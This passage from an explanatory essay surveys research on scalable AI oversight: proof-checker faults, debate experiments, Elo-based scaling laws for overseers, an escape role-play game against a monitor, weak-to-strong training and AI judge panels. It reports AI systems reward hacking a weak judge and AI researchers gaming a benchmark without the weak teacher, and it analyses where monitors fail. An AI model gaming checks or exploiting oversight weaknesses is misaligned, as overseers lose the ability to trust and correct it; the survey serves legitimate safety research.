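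Proofs can also come with code for a different theorem. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily think the code proved the main result.

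The checking program can have faults too. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about sequences of numbers. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the disproof was invalid, but Lean accepted it because of a fault in its kernel, the part that checks proofs. Lean's developers released a fix an hour after receiving a report of it. Both large proofs came out after the fix.

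The fault could have let someone "prove" anything, even to a person using comparator. A separate checker, nanoda, didn't have this fault. But Lean's language reference (2026) notes that Kumar also showed how a single false proof could exploit both the kernel's fault and an unrelated one in nanoda. Two checkers are safer than one, but they would be safer still if an attacker needed a different false proof to defeat each. A system that is very good at finding security holes might find such faults before its overseers do.

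### Work without a specification

*Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* argues that checking work is not always easier than producing it, and that people who think otherwise have been misled by examples such as equations and passwords. These are NP problems, and NP is by definition roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Outside NP, checking can be harder. For example, anyone can write a program that stops, but no method can decide for every program whether it stops.

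One reply is that an overseer doesn't have to judge every possible answer. If it asks for a program that eventually stops and receives one it can't understand, it can demand a simpler one. This works when the overseer can see that the program is hard to judge. But suppose a company hires a contractor to write part of an app. An honest contractor can avoid security holes by using simple methods, but a dishonest one can insert a fault that looks like ordinary code. The company has to check whatever code it receives, and it might not know that it should ask for a simpler version.

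A formal specification would help, but writing down exactly what the app should do, and everything it must never do, can take as much work as writing the app. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write such a specification.

| Task | What a weaker checker can do |
|---|---|
| Make a timetable without clashes | Look through it for clashes |
| Prove a theorem | Read the statement and run a proof checker |
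| Forecast next month's prices | Wait a month and compare |
| Write a program | Test it, and perhaps miss faults that appear only in rare cases |
| Show that a plan has no harmful side effects | Look for the harms it already knows about |
| Choose a promising research project | Judge whether the reasons sound convincing |

An overseer can check a price forecast against the actual prices, however clever the forecaster was, but this check comes too late if the overseer has already acted on the forecast and can't reverse the action. When a checker has to rely on its own judgment, its general ability matters much more. *Variation in Verification* (2025) had language models judge one another's answers on 12 benchmarks of mathematics, knowledge and reasoning. Models that were better at solving problems were generally better at checking answers, though the strength of the relationship varied. Errors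 by strong models were also harder to detect than errors by weak ones.

Research proposals are an important example for AI safety because developers may want AI systems to take over much of that research. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced safety researchers to score proposals written by an AI model, discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. They then tested models on 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. The best model, Claude Fable 5, preferred the same proposal as the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers.

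Random guessing would score 50%, and with 92 pairs the margin of error is about 10 points, so even the best model may have done little better than chance. The experts' agreement was also modest, at 53% before discussion. After discussion it rose to 68% for scores that researchers were strongly confident about, and the 77% applies to cases where those scores were also far apart. A commenter on *TASTE* estimated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and pointed out that Fable 5 had no web search and did little reasoning. More time might improve both the model's score and the experts' agreement.

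Baig and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. The results are too uncertain to rank the models, but being good at other work doesn't seem to have made them good at this task. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem came from a model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, which is closely related to the model that scored 60%.

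The models may have been right in some of the cases where they disagreed with the experts. To find out, someone would have to carry out the proposed research, and people would then have to agree on which project turned out better.

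## How fast does oversight fail as the capability gap grows?

An overseer that has to rely on its own judgment should do worse as the system it oversees becomes more capable. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this decline in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They had language models play four games in which one side acts as the overseer and the other tries to get past it, and compared the results with the models' general capability.

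### Ratings and slopes

Each model gets two Elo ratings for each game, one for playing the overseer and one for playing the system. If the overseer's rating is E_O and the system's is E_S, the overseer's chance of winning is:

p = 1/(1 + 10^((E_S − E_O)/400))

An overseer with the same rating as its opponent wins 50% of games. One rated 400 points lower wins 9.1%, and one rated 800 points lower wins about 1%.

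For general capability, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), where users vote for the better of two answers. They expected skill at a game to depend on this general rating, *g*, in three stages:

- E(g) = E₁ when g is at most g₁, because the model isn't capable enough to play properly
- E(g) = E₁ + α(g − g₁) when g is between g₁ and g₂
- E(g) = E₂ when g is at least g₂, because there is nothing left to improve

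The slope α is how much a model's rating in the game rises for each additional point of general rating. If α is 0.5, a model with 100 more points of general rating has 50 more points in the game.

They checked this pattern on Counting-to-21, in which two players take turns adding 1, 2, 3 or 4 to a running total and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by starting with 1 and then bringing the total to 6, 11, 16 and 21. Each model wrote a program to play the game, and the programs played one another. The ratings were flat, then rose, then levelled off once models had found the winning method, though some of the weaker models didn't fit the curve well.

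### Four oversight games

In the debate game, the overseer is a judge who reads an argument between two debaters. In the party game Mafia, five villagers try to identify and vote out one secret opponent. The third game is about detecting a hidden fault in a program, and the fourth is a role-play in which an AI system tries to escape from its developer while a monitor tries to stop it.

| Game | Overseer's skill as general rating rises | System's skill as general rating rises | Overseer's success at a 400-point gap |
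|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Rises | Rises more slowly | 13.5% |
| Hidden fault | Nearly flat | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Escape role-play | Rises | Roughly flat | 9.4% |

The success rates assume that overseers can work in a chain, with the best number of steps for each game. Debate's rate of 51.7% is much higher than the others, but only slightly above the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin. In the other games, a player who acted at random would almost never win.

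The escape role-play has the lowest success rate, 9.4%, although the system's skill there hardly depends on its general rating. A given overseer therefore does about as badly against a weak system as against a strong one. The game seems to be hard for overseers at any gap, so its low success rate is weak evidence of how fast oversight fails as the gap grows.

When the slopes differ, the size of the gap in general ratings isn't enough to predict the result. Suppose both roles have a game rating of 1000 at a general rating of 1000, and each further general point adds 1 point to an overseer's game rating but only 0.5 to a system's. An overseer at 1000 facing a system at 1400 is 200 points behind in the game and wins 24% of the time. If both gain 400 general points, the gap is still 400, but their game ratings are now equal and the overseer wins 50% of the time. If we swap the slopes, the overseer's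 chance starts at 9.1% and falls to 3.1%.

### Chains of overseers

Developers might split a large capability gap into smaller steps. A trusted model oversees a slightly more capable one, which then oversees the next. Engels and colleagues call this *nested scalable oversight*. Every step has to succeed, so the chain's probability of success is the product of the steps' probabilities.

Suppose both slopes are 1 and the final system is 400 general points above the first overseer. The table shows the chance of success for three games. In the first, the two roles are evenly matched at equal general ratings. In the others, the overseer has a built-in advantage of 400 or 800 points.

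| Steps | No advantage | 400-point advantage | 800-point advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 50.0% | 90.9% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 57.7% | 94.0% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 55.7% | 93.8% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 52.0% | 93.2% |

In a two-step chain, an overseer with no advantage is 200 points behind at each step, so it wins each step 24% of the time and both steps 5.8% of the time. With a 400-point advantage, it is 200 points ahead at each step, so it wins each step 76% of the time and both steps 57.7% of the time. Chains therefore help only if the game already favours the overseer, and too many steps hurt because each one is another chance to fail.

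When the slopes are equal, chains also don't stop the chance of success from falling as the gap grows. With a 400-point advantage and steps of 200 points, that chance is 57.7% for a gap of 400 points, 33% for 800 and 6% for 2,000. If the overseer's slope is steeper than the system's, later steps get easier, and the whole chain's chance of success can stay well above zero however long the chain gets.

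These calculations treat the steps as independent. If the same weakness decided both steps of the two-step chain, the chance that both succeed would be closer to 76% than to 57.7%. Developers may also have to repeat the process for each new generation of systems. If oversight has a 90% chance of working in each generation and a failure can't be undone, the chance that it has never failed drops below half by the seventh generation.

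### How far to trust the numbers

The models' general ratings run from 1103 to 1377. At that 274-point gap, users would prefer the strongest model's answer to the weakest's about 83% of the time. A 400-point gap is outside the range of the data, so the success rates given for it are extrapolated from the fitted lines, on the assumption that no skill levels off.

User votes are also a questionable measure of general capability. People may vote for a pleasant style, and Dhar and colleagues found that the votes don't consistently track ARC-AGI scores. Because the design assumes a single general rating, it can show that the rating predicts some skills badly, but not which other abilities would predict them better.

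The tests date from early 2025, and the strongest model was a version of GPT-4o, which is far behind current systems. The models were only playing roles that the researchers had assigned, and one model often refused to play the escape game. Each of the four debate sets had only 20 questions, and on one set the judges' skill hardly rose with their general rating. The directions of the slopes are probably more reliable than the percentages, but even the directions could be different for newer models.

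### Slopes and the two views

If intelligence is one-dimensional, we would expect more capable models to be better at most of the eight roles (two in each game). Skill clearly rose with the general rating in five of them, which modestly supports this view. The flat line for debaters isn't strong evidence against it, because when debaters improve together, their improvements may cancel each other out.

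However, a general capability lead helped much more in some games than in others. In the hidden-fault game, stronger models did better as the system largely because they were better programmers. Their working faults were no harder to detect than those of weaker models. Even within one game, then, a model can be better at programming without being better at concealment, as the task-specific view predicts.

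An overseer's built-in advantage matters as much as the capability gap. When the gap is 400 points, an equal advantage raises the overseer's chance of success in one step from 9.1% to 50%. An overseer might get such an advantage from specialised training, better information or a rule that limits the system's options, without becoming more capable overall.

### When weaker parties judge debates

Other experiments also suggest that the general capability gap alone is a poor guide to how well oversight works. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a stronger model solved programming problems or ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and a weaker model judged whether each answer was right. The judge heard either the stronger model's case for its answer alone, or that case plus a response from a critic that could agree or disagree. The last column shows how much adding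 the critic changed the judge's score, which is the average of how well it identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones.

| Stronger model and judge | Problems each can solve alone | Gain from the critic (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | 62.5%, 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | 60.5%, 28.8% | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B (programming) | 73.7%, 65.2% | 14.0 |
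| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B (programming) | 67.7%, 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B (programming) | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 |

The judge that was furthest behind gained about as much as any other. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Five pairs are too few to establish this as a rule. The table shows gains, not final accuracy, so a large gap may still lower the judge's accuracy, with the critic making up only part of the loss.

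In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological subject, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among people who instead questioned a single AI adviser, which might be arguing for either statement, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

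This is encouraging, but the people who read debates started below chance, partly because the researchers balanced the sample so that about half held a false belief about the subject. Guessing at random would have raised their accuracy to 50%, which is more than half of the improvement. Only about 90 people took part in this version, so their accuracy after the debate isn't clearly better than guessing.

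Among AI judges without any planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall could be due to chance. Debaters could also exploit people's weaknesses. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, manipulative styles of argument moved people's verdicts by 8.6 points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

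A model trained on a judge's verdicts, unlike the stronger party in these experiments, can learn to produce wrong answers that the judge accepts, a form of *reward hacking*. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems using verdicts from a weaker model that never changed. At first the two were about equally good at the problems. As the trained model improved, its rewards kept rising, but after a while its accuracy fell because the judge was accepting more wrong answers.

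Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one, compared with 77.3% for training on the true answers. A weaker judge led to faster reward hacking, but a second round of debate made up for this. The researchers had to limit the critic to at most 150 words because, without a limit, it learned to win almost every time by writing at length, whether or not the answer was wrong. A capability gap can therefore do more damage over thousands of training steps than a single test would show.

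### Learning from a weaker teacher

A weaker party can also try to train a stronger one directly. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes the first well-known experiments, by Burns and colleagues in 2023. They trained a model at the level of GPT-4 on answers from a model at the level of GPT-2, and the student did much better than its teacher. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives their measure of success, the *performance gap recovered*:

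(student's score − teacher's score) / (score after training on true answers − teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 72%, and the same student trained on true answers 90%, the result is 12/30, or 0.4.

A student can outdo its teacher because it already has relevant knowledge from earlier training, and the teacher's answers mainly show it what the task is. If the teacher's mistakes are random, the student can find the pattern behind the correct answers. But if the teacher always approves of long answers, the student may learn to approve of them too. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in a simplified setting, the student improves at first and then reaches a limit set by the teacher's bias. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) found that the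 student often did worse than its teachers on data unlike the training data.

In April 2026, AI systems working as researchers made a large advance on a small version of the problem. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that two people spent seven days adjusting earlier methods and recovered 0.23 of the performance gap between two small models. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 0.97 in five days. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the copies' best method recovered 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, but produced no significant improvement when tested on the much larger Claude Sonnet 4.

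The AI researchers could submit as many attempts as they liked and see how each one scored against the true answers, which somebody overseeing a superhuman system wouldn't have. Some of the AI researchers also found ways to score well without using the weak teacher, and the human researchers had to detect and disqualify these attempts.

Giving advice may be easier than giving answers. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, had a weaker model comment on a stronger model's answer, which the stronger model then revised:

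| Test | Stronger model alone | After the weaker model's comments |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced science questions | 50.5% | 52.0% |
| Following precise instructions | 61.6% | 72.1% |
| Competition mathematics | 71.7% | 75.0% |

In mathematics, the critic could solve only 40% of the problems itself, but the improvement was only two problems out of 60. The gain in science was equally small. The gain for instructions was larger, but much of it may come from having a second try rather than from the comments. When the researchers deliberately reused comments that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, the model still scored 68.3%. They didn't test revision without comments.

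They also trained the stronger model on what it had learned from the comments, and it improved again. For this training they kept only comments that led to a correct answer, which requires knowing the correct answer. The stronger model was also trying to do the task well, and a system with other aims could ignore the advice.

### Several overseers

If overseers have different strengths, a group might do better than any one member. Suppose one overseer catches 80% of one kind of fault and 20% of another, and a second overseer does the reverse. A system that faces only the first overseer can escape detection 80% of the time by committing the second kind of fault. If either overseer can raise the alarm and their mistakes are independent, together they catch 84% of each kind (1 − 0.2 × 0.8). But they also raise more false alarms. If each wrongly flags 5% of harmless actions, the pair wrongly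 flags nearly 10%.

A majority vote can waste a specialist's skill. If three overseers have chances of 80%, 20% and 20% of catching a fault, at least two of them will catch it only 30% of the time. The specialist alone would catch it 80% of the time, and if any one of them could raise the alarm, they would catch it 87% of the time.

If ability were strictly one-dimensional, a stronger overseer would catch everything a weaker one does, so adding weaker overseers would achieve nothing. Panels of AI judges come close to this. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families questions such as whether one statement follows from another. The effective number of independent votes is k/(1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that is 9/4.13, or about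 2.2. An unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be worth only about 2.6 votes.

The panel was right 72.0% of the time on one set of questions, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On the other two sets the best member did better than the panel, scoring 84.2% to 77.7% and 91.2% to 88.7%. Kohli counted an answer as right if it matched the majority of 100 people, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable disagreements with that majority.

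It can also be hard to know which member of a jury is best, because a judge's rank depends on the kind of judging. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) compared 16 small models as judges. Phi-4 was the best at deciding whether answers were right when it could see the correct answer, but came ninth at rating the quality of conversations. On the first task, the best models agreed so closely that juries of three added only 0.06 percentage points.

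Groups of people did better in Carro and colleagues' experiments. After reading a debate, groups that gave confident answers more weight in a vote were right 65.3% of the time, up from 45.8% before it. But individuals in the same pool were right about 61% of the time after the debate, so most of the gain came from the debate rather than the voting. Discussing the question afterwards didn't help.

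For AI panels, variety mattered more than size. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven judges based on different models from 58.3% to 64.3%, but lowered the accuracy of seven copies of one model from 50.9% to 48.1%. In the panels of copies, judges in the minority were more likely to give up a right answer than a wrong one.

Developers may find it hard to preserve such variety. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that more capable models tend to make more similar mistakes and that AI judges favour models similar to themselves. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although on a multiple-choice version of the questions the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

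In the same study, across 12 pairs of models, the stronger student gained more from a weak teacher on tasks where the two made different mistakes. Jeon and colleagues also got better results by using several weak teachers and learning to give more weight to the more accurate ones. When conditions changed, their method beat the alternatives by over 30%.
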